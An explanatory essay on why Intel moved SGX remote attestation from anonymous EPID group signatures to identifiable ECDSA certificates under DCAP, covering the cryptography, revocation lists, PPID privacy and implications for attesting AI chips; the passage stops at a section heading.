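# Why Intel replaced anonymous EPID attestation with identifiable ECDSA attestation, and what it implies for AI chips

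## What SGX attestation proves and what Intel changed

Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a feature of some Intel processors, lets a program keep part of its code and data in an enclave, a region of memory that the processor isolates from the operating system and the machine's owner. Remote attestation gives a distant party signed proof that certain software is running on genuine hardware in a known state. SGX processors first made these proofs with Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a signature scheme that hid which chip had signed. Intel later added a method that uses ECDSA, an ordinary elliptic-curve signature in which one public key matches one private key. Under this method, each platform (one physical machine) has its own certificate. On 2 April 2025, Intel shut down the web service that checked the anonymous signatures, leaving only the identifiable method.

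Attestation can also guard AI models. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a 2023 Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a manufacturer that releases a machine-learning model, or the key to decrypt it, only to a device that has passed attestation. Designers of such a check for AI chips have to decide whether a chip should prove only that it is genuine or also which chip it is, and Intel has tried both approaches.

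### A hospital and a rented server

Suppose a hospital rents a server to run analysis software over its patients' scans. The rental company controls the operating system and houses the machine, so on an ordinary server its staff could read the scans. *Intel SGX Explained* describes nearly the same case, in which the code that decrypts the images, processes them and encrypts the results runs inside an enclave, while the code that receives and stores encrypted files stays outside. The hospital, connected only over the internet, needs a way to check that the enclave exists and that the rental company isn't running the same program without one.

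The processor's part in the answer is a measurement. While an enclave loads, the processor logs the contents of each page of memory, its position and its security settings, and reduces the log to a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the log changes. The rest is an exchange of messages, which Anati, Gueron and colleagues, in *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing*, Intel's 2013 account of the design, set out roughly like this:

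1. The hospital sends a challenge that contains a fresh random number, so that nobody can reply with a recording of an earlier exchange.
2. The enclave generates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and hashes the public key together with its reply to the challenge.
3. The processor produces a report that holds the enclave's measurement, the security level of the hardware and the hash from step 2. It adds an authentication code that only an enclave on the same machine can check.
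4. A special enclave on that machine, the quoting enclave, checks the code and replaces it with a signature that outsiders can verify. The output is a quote, the signed data structure that carries an SGX attestation.
5. The hospital has the quote checked and, if the result satisfies it, uses the enclave's new public key to send its secrets.

The scheme would fail without step 2, because the rental company could start a genuine enclave, forward its genuine quote, and then collect the scans itself. The quote covers the enclave's public key, so the hospital can encrypt the scans to that key, and only the enclave can read them.

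The hospital's side of the exchange has two roles. The verifier checks whether the quote is valid, and the relying party acts on the result, in this case by sending patient data. Birkholz and colleagues note that one organisation can play both roles, but under EPID, Intel was the verifier. The hospital would have sent the quote to the Intel Attestation Service (IAS), which was free, and acted on the reply.

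What a valid quote proves is fairly narrow. Software with a particular hash is running in an enclave, on a genuine Intel processor, at a particular level of security patching. The hospital still has to know which hash to expect and to have some reason to think well of the program behind it. The rental company can load whatever it likes into an enclave, and the protection, as Costan and Devadas explain, is that the customer refuses to send data when the hash is unfamiliar. (They were not admirers of the result. They judged that the limits of SGX's guarantees, in its original version, ruled it out for a security-conscious developer.)

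The proof also depends on the signing key staying inside the chip. In *Enhanced Privacy ID*, Brickell and Li (2009) treat this as a precondition for any remote check of hardware. An attacker who extracts a key can sign for an enclave that does not exist, and a verifier cannot tell the forgery from a genuine attestation until someone revokes the key.

### Why a certificate gives a device away

The simplest way to sign quotes would be to give every chip its own key pair and a certificate in which the manufacturer vouches for the public key. The chip would send the certificate with each signed quote, and the verifier would use it to check the signature. Brickell and Li, two security architects at Intel who designed EPID, considered this option before proposing EPID. They raised no objection to its security and granted that it scales, since a manufacturer can issue as many certificates as it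 wants. But they objected that each certificate is unique to its device, so a verifier can use it to trace the device and everything the device has attested to.

For example, a laptop owner might attest to her bank, which knows her name, and to a film-streaming service, which does not. (Brickell and Li had both online banking and film protection in mind as uses.) Both firms receive the same certificate, so if they compare records, the streaming service learns her name and the bank learns what she watches.

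The certificate for the hospital's server doesn't reveal any patient's identity. The hospital would learn whether today's server is the one it had last week, and customers who pooled their records could start to count the rental company's machines. The rental company might or might not mind, but its loss would be commercial and much less serious than the laptop owner's.

A group signature removes the identifying certificate. The manufacturer publishes one public key for a whole group of chips, and each chip holds a different private key. The public key verifies any member's signature, so the verifier learns that a member of the group signed but not which one. Brickell and Li wanted signatures to be anonymous, meaning nobody can work out which chip made a signature, and unlinkable, meaning nobody can tell whether the same chip made two signatures. Replacing a serial number with a permanent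 nickname would, loosely speaking, make signatures anonymous but not unlinkable.

They illustrated the difference with a driver's licence. A restaurant could check that a guest's licence was valid and that the guest was old enough to drink, but if the guest came back the next night, it could not tell that it had seen the licence before.

Even Intel could not tell which chip had produced an EPID signature. Many group signature schemes have a manager who can open a signature and identify the signer. *Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2007) deliberately omits this power because whoever held it could trace people without their knowledge. The omission made revocation much harder, since Intel would have to block a compromised chip without being able to identify it. EPID extends Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), an earlier anonymous signature scheme for security chips, and its main advance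 is additional methods for this kind of revocation.

### From EPID to ECDSA

Brickell and Li dated their paper 17 August 2007, ahead of an electronic privacy workshop that October. Six years later, Anati and colleagues described SGX attestation and gave privacy as the reason for choosing EPID. They wrote that ordinary signatures raise privacy concerns when a platform uses a small number of keys throughout its life.

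SGX reached buyers in the autumn of 2015. Intel had presented it as part of its 6th Generation Core processors, known as Skylake, but Cutress (2015), in *Software Guard Extensions on Specific Skylake CPUs Only*, reported on 5 October that only certain versions of the chips would have it. Intel's *Product Change Notification* (2015) listed 26 October as the first availability date for revised chips, and Williamson, in *Intel to Enable SGX on Latest Batch of Skylake CPUs*, identified the revision as the one that enabled SGX. Intel offered an attestation service, IAS, alongside SGX and built it around EPID.

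Intel added the second method, ECDSA attestation, at the end of 2018 with a set of software and services called Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP). Organisations can use DCAP to build their own attestation services instead of sending quotes to IAS, which Intel said large customers had been asking for. Intel (2018) dated one early set of DCAP release notes 7 December, and explained DCAP's purpose two days later in *An update on 3rd Party Attestation*. DCAP needs a processor feature called Flexible Launch Control, which lets the platform's owner, rather than Intel, control which enclaves may start. EPID remained available at this stage, since IAS kept running and the Xeon E server chips for which Intel designed DCAP could use either method.

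Intel broke with EPID in 2021 with its 3rd Generation Xeon Scalable processors, code-named Ice Lake Server, which brought SGX to its main line of data-centre chips. According to an Intel support article, these processors do not support EPID, so IAS could not verify their quotes. The summary below combines that article with Intel's guide to which chips can use DCAP and its list of current SGX processors and their launch dates.

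| Processors with SGX | EPID | ECDSA |
|---|---|---|
| 6th and 7th Generation Core | Yes | No |
| 8th Generation Core and newer consumer chips | Yes | Only with Flexible Launch Control |
| Xeon E-2100 series | Yes | Top three models only, with suitable firmware |
| Xeon E-2200 and E-2300 series | Yes | Yes |
| 3rd Generation Xeon Scalable and later, Xeon D-1700 and later, Xeon Max, Xeon 6 | No | Yes |

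Whether a processor supports EPID depends more on its market than on its release date. In 2021, Intel left EPID out of its large data-centre processors but supported both EPID and ECDSA in the Xeon E-2300 series, a line for small servers launched in the third quarter. It is therefore unlikely that Intel had found EPID broken or lost the ability to build it. Intel seems to have dropped EPID from the larger processors because of something specific to data centres.

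After that, the anonymous scheme lasted only as long as the chips that used it. Intel's *End of Life Announcement* told customers that the company had restricted the IAS development environment, where programmers tested their software, as of 29 September 2024, and that it planned to close the whole service the following spring. Intel closed it on 2 April 2025 for every active version of the interface. Owners of a Xeon E-2300 could move to ECDSA on the same machine, but owners of a 6th Generation Core chip were left with no attestation method that Intel supported.

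Intel removed the EPID code last. Intel (2026) reported in release notes dated 5 March 2026, for version 2.28.100.1 of the SGX platform software for Linux, that it had removed EPID remote attestation and no longer distributed the EPID versions of the quoting enclave and of the enclave that supplied its keys. It also reported removing the EPID simulation library from the companion development kit in the same round of changes.

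### The reason Intel gave

Intel explained on its end-of-life page that many of the products that had used EPID attestation were past the date when it stopped servicing them, and that more recent products supported only ECDSA. Intel therefore "elected to focus future enabling support on more recent products."

Intel's recent products supported only ECDSA, which is an adequate reason to close a free web service for a shrinking stock of old machines. But Intel had designed those products that way, so this doesn't explain why it abandoned anonymous attestation. An explanation has to account for Intel's earlier decision to leave EPID out of the Xeon Scalable line.

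In a support article last reviewed in October 2022, Intel wrote that it had dropped EPID from the newer Scalable chips "primarily" because data-centre customers and the surrounding industry had moved to ECDSA, which gave them more control and made them less reliant on Intel's infrastructure. This is the most direct evidence there is, but it is one sentence from the vendor, written after the decision, and "primarily" leaves room for other causes. The sentence also does not make clear whether customers objected to anonymity or only to depending on Intel, since switching to ECDSA would have addressed either complaint. Intel's current attestation page, *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation*, lists the need to "prevent platform anonymity where it is not permitted" among the uses of ECDSA, though as the last of five.

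That leaves three candidate explanations, which could all be partly true:

- Revocation cost too much: shutting out a compromised chip that nobody can identify takes extra work each time a chip signs or a verifier checks, whereas a manufacturer can withdraw an ordinary certificate by adding its serial number to a list.
- Verification ran through Intel: customers who wanted to check quotes on their own premises, without calling an Intel web service, needed a different system, and anonymity went out with the old one.
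- Customers did not want anonymity: the firms that bought SGX servers for data centres had little use for hiding which machine had signed, and some of them needed to know.

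## How EPID hid a chip and still allowed it to be revoked

Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published DAA in 2004. They designed it for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip for laptops and other computers. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, included it in version 1.2 of its TPM specification. Each DAA signature contains a number B, the base, and a second number K, which the chip computes from B and its own secret. If the chip picks a new random base for every signature, nobody can link its signatures. If it derives the base from the verifier's name, that verifier sees the same K each time and recognises the chip when it returns.

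Brickell and Li explained in 2007 that neither option worked well for revocation. With random bases, a verifier can block a compromised chip only after someone has extracted its private key and made the key public. With a named base, a verifier can block any K it distrusts, but it can also link everything the chip does there. It can't warn other verifiers about the chip, because the same chip shows each of them a different K. Privacy advocates also disliked the named base.

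An attacker who stole a key and kept it secret was therefore fairly safe. Suppose a server gives film-decryption keys to any device that can sign as a genuine chip. The attacker extracts one chip's private key, uses it to obtain a film key, and builds the film key into a program for copying films. Investigators who find the program can extract the film key and look up the signature that obtained it, but they still don't have the stolen private key and can't tell which chip it came from. *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation* (Brickell and Li, 2010) uses this case to explain why EPID lets a revocation manager block a chip based on a past signature.

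Their 2010 paper also made the scheme's keys and signatures much smaller. The 2007 version used RSA arithmetic and needed a 670-byte private key and 2,800-byte signatures for roughly 100-bit security. The 2010 version has a 129-byte private key and a 257-byte signature at 128-bit security, which matters for a chip with little protected storage. *Intel SGX Remote Attestation is not sufficient* (Swami, 2017) identifies the 2010 scheme as the one behind SGX.

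### Joining the group

The scheme uses sets of elements that multiply together much as numbers do. Raising an element B to a power f is quick, but computing f from B and B^f is infeasible. The scheme also needs a pairing, a function e that takes one element from each of two such sets and satisfies e(u^a, v^b) = e(u, v)^(ab), so an exponent can be moved from one element to the other. With a pairing, a chip can check that someone has used a secret exponent correctly without learning the exponent.

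To set up a group of chips, the issuer (Intel, in the case of SGX) publishes fixed elements g₁, h₁ and h₂ from one set and g₂ from the other. It then picks a secret number γ, which lets it admit members, and publishes w = g₂^γ. The published elements form the group public key.

Each chip then joins as follows:

1. The chip picks a secret f and a second random number y₁. It sends the issuer C = h₁^f · h₂^y₁ and proves that it knows both numbers without revealing them.
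2. The issuer picks random numbers x and y₂, computes A = (g₁ · C · h₂^y₂)^(1/(x+γ)), and sends back A, x and y₂.
3. The chip adds y₁ and y₂ to get y, and checks that e(A, w · g₂^x) = e(g₁ · h₁^f · h₂^y, g₂).
4. The chip stores A, x, y and f as its private key.

The values A, x and y act as a certificate on f, and making one requires γ. The issuer certifies f without learning it, because for every possible f, some y₁ would have produced the same C. More computing power would not help the issuer determine which f was used.

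The equation in step 3 lets the chip check the certificate without knowing γ. Since w = g₂^γ, the product w · g₂^x equals g₂^(x+γ). The pairing moves the exponent x+γ to A, where it cancels the exponent 1/(x+γ) from step 2 and leaves g₁ · h₁^f · h₂^y.

The chip gets this protection only if it runs the join protocol itself, as SGX platforms did. An issuer that generates f and keeps a copy can recognise the device's signatures. Intel also offered EPID to makers of other devices, and its key-generation subsidiary produced complete private keys in bulk for those manufacturers to fuse into each device.

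### Signing and checking a signature

To sign a message, such as the contents of a quote, the chip picks a random base B and computes K = B^f. It also disguises its certificate by picking a random number a and computing T = A · h₂^a. It then has to convince the verifier that T hides a genuine certificate from the issuer and that the certified secret is the same f that turns B into K.

The chip does this with a proof that reveals only that the statement is true. For the part that deals with K, the chip picks a random number r and computes R = B^r. It hashes R with the message, the group public key and the other public values to get c, then computes s = r + c·f. The signature includes c and s but not r or f. The verifier computes B^s · K^(−c). If K = B^f, this equals B^(r + cf − cf) = B^r = R, so the verifier can repeat the hash and check whether the result is c.

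A forger who doesn't know f would need to know c before choosing R, but c depends on R. The random r, used once and then discarded, keeps s from revealing f. Changing the message changes the hash, so the signature is valid only for the original message.

The chip handles x, a and a combination of a, x and y in the same way, using a second equation that holds only if T contains a certificate made with γ. The basic signature has eight values: B, K, T, the hash c and four responses like s. The verifier needs only these values, the message and the group public key.

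Brickell and Li proved that nobody can forge a signature using only revoked keys, assuming the strong Diffie-Hellman problem is hard. An attacker who has extracted several private keys therefore cannot combine them into a working key for a new member.

### Why nobody can link or open a signature

Suppose the hospital's rented server signs one quote on Monday and another on Tuesday. The hospital holds B and K from Monday and B′ and K′ from Tuesday. T differs each time because the server disguises its certificate with a new random number, and new random numbers also hide the responses. The two signatures share only f, so to link them the hospital would have to decide whether the same exponent turns B into K and B′ into K′. Cryptographers call this the decisional Diffie-Hellman problem, and the designers placed B and K in a set where they believed it to be hard.

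Intel knows more than the hospital does, because it chose x, computed A and holds γ. But for any member's A, some value of a would have produced the T in the signature, so Intel can't use T to tell which member signed. The signature also contains nothing encrypted for the issuer to decrypt later. To recognise the chip, Intel would need f, which it didn't learn during the join.

Brickell and Li defined this anonymity precisely, using a game in which the attacker plays the issuer, creating the group's keys and admitting every chip. The attacker can collect signatures from all the chips and take the private keys of all but two. One of those two then signs a message, and the attacker has to guess which. They proved that no attacker can guess meaningfully better than chance, provided that the Diffie-Hellman problem is hard and the hash function behaves like a random function.

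The protection does not cover an attacker who takes either chip's private key or puts a past signature from either chip on the revocation list. The rules of the game forbid both, because either would let the attacker win easily.

### Revoking a chip that nobody can identify

**Revocation by private key.** This method requires the extracted key itself. When someone finds one on the internet or in software, the revocation manager checks that it is a valid member's key and adds its f to the private-key revocation list. For each signature, the verifier takes B and K and computes B^f for every f on the list. If any result equals K, the stolen key made the signature. The chip takes no part in this check and doesn't need to see the list.

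Anyone who has f can run the same test on old signatures, so a revoked chip also loses anonymity for its past signatures. Brickell and Li intended this as a penalty, which seems fair if the owner extracted the key but less fair if a thief did. They also argued that an issuer could not abuse the method to trace an honest chip, because it would first need to know the chip's f.

**Revocation by signature** requires a valid signature that the manager has reason to think came from a stolen key, like the one that obtained the film key. The manager copies B and K from that signature onto the signature revocation list as a pair, (Bᵢ, Kᵢ). From then on, each time a chip in the group signs, it has to prove that it did not make the listed signature. It does this by proving that Kᵢ ≠ Bᵢ^f for its own f, without revealing f. *Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID)*, an undated set of slides by Brickell and Li, calls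 this a "Not My Pseudonym Proof".

The 2007 paper has a version that is fairly easy to follow. For one listed pair, the chip picks a random number z and computes U = Bᵢ^z, V = Kᵢ^z and W = U^f. It proves that it computed all three correctly, using the same f as in its signature, and the verifier checks that V and W differ. If the chip had made the listed signature, then Kᵢ would equal Bᵢ^f, and V and W would both equal Bᵢ^(fz). An innocent chip gets two different values, and the random z disguises them. (The 2010 scheme replaces this with a proof by Camenisch and Shoup that does the same job.)

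A listed chip cannot complete the proof, so it produces no signature. Its earlier signatures stay unlinkable, apart from the one on the list. But anyone who could add any signature to the list could find the chip that made it by challenging chips one after another and seeing which failed to answer. Brickell and Li therefore had the revocation manager sign the list, and each chip checks the manager's signature before it responds. They also had the manager confirm that each entry came from a valid signature, to stop a malicious verifier from inserting its own pairs.

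They knew that the method could be used for surveillance. Their slides propose a government identity card whose revocation list doubles as a watch list. The safeguard is that a chip can check whether it is on the list, whereas it cannot detect a group manager secretly opening its signatures. But in the identity-card example, the card's policy determines when it alerts its owner to being listed.

Swami also pointed out that one stolen key can take up many entries on the revocation list. An attacker may make hundreds of signatures before the manager notices the first. The manager can't tell whether a newly suspicious signature came from a key that is already on the list, because EPID makes signatures unlinkable even for the manager. It therefore has to add every suspicious signature, and the list can grow well beyond the number of compromised chips.

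**Revocation by the issuer.** The 2007 scheme had a third method, which let the issuer revoke a chip without having its key or any of its signatures. When a chip joined, it also gave the issuer a K computed from a base determined by the issuer's name. The issuer stored this K and could later add it to a separate revocation list, for example because a member had left the group. Chips then proved that they were not on that list either. The 2010 scheme omits this method, and its join gives the issuer no such value. Under that version, Intel could know which machine an attacker had broken into but be unable to revoke its existing key individually, unless Intel also had the key or one of its signatures.

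### Why old signatures cannot be checked against a new list

A signature made on Monday includes one proof for each entry on Monday's signature revocation list. If the manager adds an entry on Tuesday, the verifier has no proof for it and cannot make one, because that requires the chip's secret, f. The verifier has only B and K from the old signature and the new pair from the list, and signatures are unlinkable because it is hard to tell whether two such pairs were made with the same secret. If verifiers could do this check by themselves, they could also link any two signatures.

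A verifier can test a signature it stored years ago against today's private-key list, because the list's entries are values of f. To check against a newer signature list, it has to ask the chip for a new signature. For this reason, the verifier sends the latest signature list with its challenge, and verification fails if the chip and the verifier used different versions.

### What the lists cost

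Nearly all of the computation in EPID is exponentiation, such as computing B^f. Brickell and Li calculated that, with no revocations, signing a message takes four exponentiations, and verifying the signature takes three exponentiations and one pairing. Each entry on the private-key list adds one exponentiation for the verifier and none for the chip. Each entry on the signature list adds three for the chip and two for the verifier, or two for the chip and one for the verifier if the chip batches its proofs.

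The table below applies these figures to lists of three lengths. The verifier's pairing is additional work that does not depend on the length of the list.

| Exponentiations per signature | No entries | 10 entries | 1,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private-key list: chip | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Private-key list: verifier | 3 | 13 | 1,003 |
| Signature list: chip | 4 | 34 | 3,004 |
| Signature list: verifier | 3 | 23 | 2,003 |
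| Signature list, batched: chip | 4 | 24 | 2,004 |
| Signature list, batched: verifier | 3 | 13 | 1,003 |

A signature list is the more troublesome of the two because every honest chip in the group must compute a proof for each entry on the list every time it signs. The signature includes these proofs, so it grows with the list and is 257 bytes only when the list is empty.

According to the slides, signing takes under 20 milliseconds, and each entry on the signature list adds under 10. At 10 milliseconds each, ten entries would add a tenth of a second and 1,000 would add ten seconds. These figures are only a rough guide, because the slides don't specify the processor. A chip can do almost all of the work before it receives the message to sign, as long as it already has the list. The designers expected revocation to be rare, and described the scheme as efficient provided the list is short.

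They also had two ways to keep the revocation list short. One was to divide chips into smaller groups. Brickell and Li gave the example of a group of 10,000 members, of which at most 2% would need revoking, so the list would have no more than 200 entries. At the 2010 rates, without batching, a list of 200 would require 604 exponentiations for each signature. But the verifier has to know a chip's group to pick the right public key, so a smaller group leaves the chip fewer others to hide among.

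The other way is to create a new group once the revocation list gets too long. Each chip proves to the issuer that it belongs to the old group and has not been revoked, then joins the new group with a new private key. The new group starts with an empty list, but every unrevoked chip has to contact the issuer to join.

### How SGX used the scheme

*OPERA* (Chen, Zhang and Lai, 2019), a proposal for an alternative attestation service, describes how an SGX platform obtained its EPID key from Intel over the internet. The platform first sent Intel's provisioning service its Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), a number unique to that platform, and the version of its security-critical components. Intel checked the PPID and assigned the platform to a group. The provisioning enclave, an Intel-written program on the platform, then ran the join and saved the private key in encrypted form for the quoting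 enclave.

Intel had to be sure that each request to join EPID came from one of its own processors. According to Swami, a second Intel enclave derived a signing key from a processor secret that Intel also had on record, and used it to sign the request with ECDSA. Intel therefore relied on an identifiable signature to admit each platform to its anonymous scheme.

Swami objected that sending the PPID "essentially destroys the anonymity of the platform" during the join, and argued that Intel could have designed a join that avoided this. Intel did know which platforms had joined, but Brickell and Li's proof already assumes an issuer that knows this and tries to recognise the platforms' signatures later. A quote carried only the ID of the platform's group, so, as Chen and colleagues put it, neither the customer nor Intel would learn from it which platform had run the enclave.

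In SGX, the join protocol's guarantee that the issuer never learns f depended on trusting Intel's account of one step in its own manufacturing. During provisioning, the platform encrypted its EPID private key and uploaded a copy to Intel, so that an owner who wiped the machine could recover it. According to Swami, the encryption key came from two secrets in the processor. Intel kept a copy of one and maintained that it kept no copy of the other. Swami had no evidence that Intel had kept the second secret, but he advised readers to assume that Intel could work out every private key, because outsiders could not tell how that secret had got into the chip.

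Intel grouped platforms by processor type and patch version. Chen and colleagues, citing Intel's documentation, reported that each group contained millions of machines. A verifier could use the group ID to tell roughly what kind of machine had signed, but would have had difficulty identifying the individual platform in a group that large.

Sorting platforms this way also let Intel revoke a whole group at once. IAS kept a list of revoked groups in addition to the private-key and signature lists, and Intel specified a separate result for each of the three. Revoking a group requires neither a stolen key nor a suspicious signature, and it reveals nothing about any one member. It is also easy to check, since every quote identifies its group. But it shuts out every honest platform in the group along with the compromised ones. For a group whose patches were out of date, IAS had a milder result that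 left the relying party to decide whether to trust the quote.

To check a quote, the hospital would first have used the server's group ID to fetch the group's signature revocation list from IAS. It would then have passed the list to the server, received a quote with the necessary proofs, and sent the quote to IAS. If Intel had published a newer list in the meantime, IAS would have reported a version mismatch, and the hospital would have had to fetch the new list and ask the server to sign again. Intel suggested that customers keep a copy of the list and download it again only after a mismatch. When a group had no revoked signatures, IAS returned an empty list and the server had nothing extra to prove.

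### Linkable and unlinkable quotes

Each IAS customer also chose between linkable and unlinkable signatures when it registered, and IAS rejected quotes of the other kind. Linkable mode used the named base from DAA. All signatures for one customer shared a base B, so a platform always produced the same K for that customer. IAS returned B and K as a pseudonym, and two quotes from one group with the same pseudonym came from the same private key. The customer could therefore recognise a returning platform without learning its PPID. Two customers could not match their records, because their bases differed.

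Unlinkable signatures leave a service open to fraud. The designers explain in their slides that somebody who extracts one key can use it to open any number of accounts with the same institution, and each will look like a different device. So they recommended a named base for registering accounts. A bank could use a permanent name, while a film service such as Netflix could change the name every day. The daily change would stop two machines from using the same stolen key on the same day, without letting the company track a customer from one day to the next.

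Swami argued that SGX signatures could never be unlinkable because the first 16 bytes of the base were always the customer's ID. Intel's specification does require that ID in the first 16 bytes of the field that determines the base, but the field is 32 bytes long. If the quoting enclave fills the other 16 with fresh random bytes each time, every signature has a new base, and two signatures for the same customer are as hard to link as any others. The ID shows which customer requested the quote, but it does not by itself reveal which platform produced it.

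## How ECDSA attestation identifies a platform

For ECDSA attestation, Intel chose to give each device its own certificate, an approach Brickell and Li had rejected in 2007. A verifier follows a chain of signatures from the quote back to Intel, and that chain includes a certificate Intel issued for that platform alone. Intel published the design in a 2018 white paper by Scarlata and colleagues. *DCAP-Attestation Framework*, documentation from the confidential-computing company enclaive, covers much of the same material.

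### The chain from Intel to the quote

Each key in the chain vouches for the next:

1. **Intel's root key.** Intel signs the root certificate itself, so a verifier needs an authentic copy in advance. It expires at the end of 2049.
2. **An intermediate key.** Intel has one for platforms with a single processor and another for platforms with several.
3. **The Provisioning Certification Key (PCK).** This key belongs to one platform at one security-patch level. Intel signs a PCK certificate for it, which lasts about seven years.
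4. **The attestation key.** The platform makes this key itself and certifies it with the PCK.
5. **The quote.** The quoting enclave signs it with the attestation key.

A quote normally includes all the certificates, the public attestation key and the PCK's signature on that key. The verifier confirms that the root certificate is the one it already trusts, then checks each signature. It also checks that Intel recognises the quoting enclave. The hospital in the earlier example then still has to compare the enclave's measurement with the one it expects, as it did under EPID.

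An attacker who extracts a platform's PCK can certify their own attestation key and forge quotes with it. But every forged quote has to include that platform's certificate, because otherwise the certificate chain doesn't reach Intel.

### How a platform makes its keys

A certificate authority is normally an organisation that checks an applicant and then signs a certificate for the applicant's key. In DCAP, an Intel-written enclave on each platform, the Provisioning Certification Enclave (PCE), acts as a local certificate authority. The platform can therefore certify a new attestation key without contacting Intel. In its manual for the DCAP quote library, Intel (2025) describes the process roughly as follows:

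1. The quoting enclave asks the processor for a seal key, a secret that depends on the hardware, the patch level and the company that signed the enclave.
2. It uses the seal key to compute three blocks of random-looking data, keeps the first 320 bits and converts them into an ECDSA key pair. This pair is the attestation key.
3. It produces a report on itself that contains a hash of the public key, and gives the report to the PCE.
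4. The PCE checks that the report came from an enclave on the same machine. It then derives the PCK from secrets fused into the processor and uses it to sign the report.

The quoting enclave gets the same attestation key each time it repeats these steps, so it doesn't have to store the key. It gets a different one when the patch level changes. According to enclaive, Intel does not know the attestation key.

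The PCE could in principle have signed quotes directly with the PCK. With a separate attestation key, only Intel's PCE has to handle the PCK, while other companies can supply the software that signs quotes. Intel's *DCAP ECDSA Orientation* allows for third parties that write and sign their own quoting enclaves. These enclaves can also use other signature algorithms.

Intel can certify a chip's PCK without collecting it from the chip. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, the documentation for a secure-computing product, explains that each processor derives its PCK from a root provisioning key and that Intel keeps a copy of that key. Intel can therefore compute the public half for the certificate. It could also compute the private half, which EPID's join protocol was supposed to prevent. However, Intel holds the root key and could certify a false platform under either kind of key management,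 so the difference has limited importance for forgery.

A server with several processors needs an extra registration step, because its processors have to attest as one platform. They establish shared root keys, which the owner sends to Intel in a file called a platform manifest. If the owner sends the manifest to the registration service, Intel stores the root keys and can use them to issue later certificates. If the owner sends it with a certificate request, Intel computes the public half of the PCK and discards the root keys, but keeps other data about the platform. A flag in the PCK certificate records which method the owner used.

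### Finding the right certificate

A platform has one PPID but can have several PCK certificates, because its PCK changes with its patch level. The PCE can derive the PCK for the platform's current patch level or an earlier one, but not a later one. So if a signature matches the certificate for a given patch level, the verifier knows the platform had installed at least those patches.

When the rental company sets up a server, it can run an Intel tool that outputs the encrypted PPID, the version numbers that describe the patch level, the version of the PCE, and a separate identifier called the QE_ID. The company sends the encrypted PPID and version numbers to Intel's Provisioning Certification Service. Intel identifies the platform from the PPID and chooses the certificate based on the version numbers.

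If Intel has no certificate for a machine's exact combination of patches, it returns the one for the highest patch level that the machine satisfies, and the PCE signs with the key for that level. The company can also request a machine's certificates for all the levels that Intel currently lists and choose among them later.

The servers may have no internet access, so many operators keep the certificates in a local cache. Intel supplies software for this called the Provisioning Certificate Caching Service. Its database has a record for each platform, and a server can look up its record by QE_ID and PCE version. The encrypted PPID would not work as a lookup key because the encryption adds randomness, so the same PPID looks different each time the PCE encrypts it.

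### Who can tell which platform signed

Intel's certificate specification (2020) requires every PCK certificate to include the PPID as an unencrypted 16-byte number. Who can identify a platform therefore depends mainly on who sees its certificate.

Anyone who receives the full quote can read the PPID without a secret key or Intel's permission. Two recipients can compare PPIDs to tell whether they dealt with the same platform. The PPID does not contain the owner's name or the machine's location, so a stranger needs other records to work out whose machine it is.

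Quotes from the same platform could still be linked without the certificate, because each one contains the attestation public key and, in its header, the QE_ID. The key stays the same until the platform changes its patch level or the owner resets certain firmware settings. Intel's library can also produce a quote with an encrypted PPID in place of the certificates, but that quote still contains both identifiers, and Intel's own verification software doesn't accept it.

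Patching gives the platform a new PCK and a new attestation key, but the new certificate has the same PPID. An owner can change the QE_ID by wiping the firmware's stored settings, which is why Intel says it is not a true hardware identifier. Changing the QE_ID does little for privacy as long as the quote also includes the certificate.

The verifier has to see the certificate to check the chain. Intel's verification library returns the PPID as an optional output, which Intel suggests using to check who owns a platform. For example, if the rental company had given the hospital a list of its machines' PPIDs, the hospital could refuse a genuine quote from a machine that was not on the list. The hospital could not do this with an unlinkable EPID quote.

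**The relying party** learns as much as the verifier if it checks quotes itself, as the hospital might. If it uses a separate verifier, it may receive only a verdict and the enclave's measurement, which don't identify the platform.

**The data-centre operator** can connect a PPID to a physical machine. It knows which server it was setting up when it ran the retrieval tool, and it can read the PPID in the certificate that Intel returns. It may also have installed the server and know which customer is renting it.

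Intel can match a PPID to its own records because it issued the certificate, so it could identify the platform from any quote it received. But DCAP does not send quotes to Intel, so Intel does not routinely learn which services a platform attests to. The exception is when a customer chooses Intel as verifier, for example by using Intel Trust Authority, the company's newer attestation service. Under EPID, Intel received every quote that IAS checked but could not tell which platform had signed it.

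### The controls that remain

Intel kept two protections for the PPID, and both apply before the platform produces a quote.

The PCE always encrypts the PPID before releasing it, using a public key supplied by the enclave that requests it. Intel's production library supplies a 3,072-bit RSA key that belongs to the certification service, so other software on the machine, or someone watching the network, can't read the PPID on its way to Intel. Where privacy matters less, the design also lets the quoting enclave supply a temporary key of its own and read the PPID directly.

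This encryption protects the request to Intel, but Intel responds with a certificate that contains the PPID in plain text. Once the platform includes that certificate in its quotes, anyone who receives a quote can read the PPID.

The other protection is launch control, which determines which enclaves can start and what permissions they have. The PCE answers requests for the PPID or a PCK signature only from enclaves with the provision-key permission. Without this restriction, any program that could start an enclave might use the PPID to recognise the machine, much as a website uses a tracking cookie.

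Intel originally decided which enclaves could have this permission, but with Flexible Launch Control the platform's owner decides. The owner can replace the launch enclave, which approves other enclaves, or do without one. Intel explained in 2018 that an attestation provider could sign its own enclave and the owner could grant that enclave access to the PPID. On Linux, one version of Intel's driver gives the permission by default only to Intel's PCE and quoting enclave, and the operating system must grant access to a user who wants to start another enclave with that permission.

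Launch control protects the rental company from software on its servers that tries to obtain the PPID, but the hospital can still read the PPID in the quote, even if its enclave has no permission to request it. To prevent customers from identifying its machines, the company would have to withhold the quotes and have a third party verify them. Both the company and the hospital would have to trust that third party, since the hospital would have little reason to accept the company's own verification.

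An operator could also add anonymity on top of DCAP. Since a quoting enclave can use its own algorithm, the operator could write an enclave that joins a group signature scheme and use the PCK certificate only to admit each platform to the group. Intel admitted platforms to EPID in a similar way. But the operator would have to run the group and revoke its members, and verifiers would have to trust the operator to admit only genuine platforms.

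### Revoking one platform and judging a patch level

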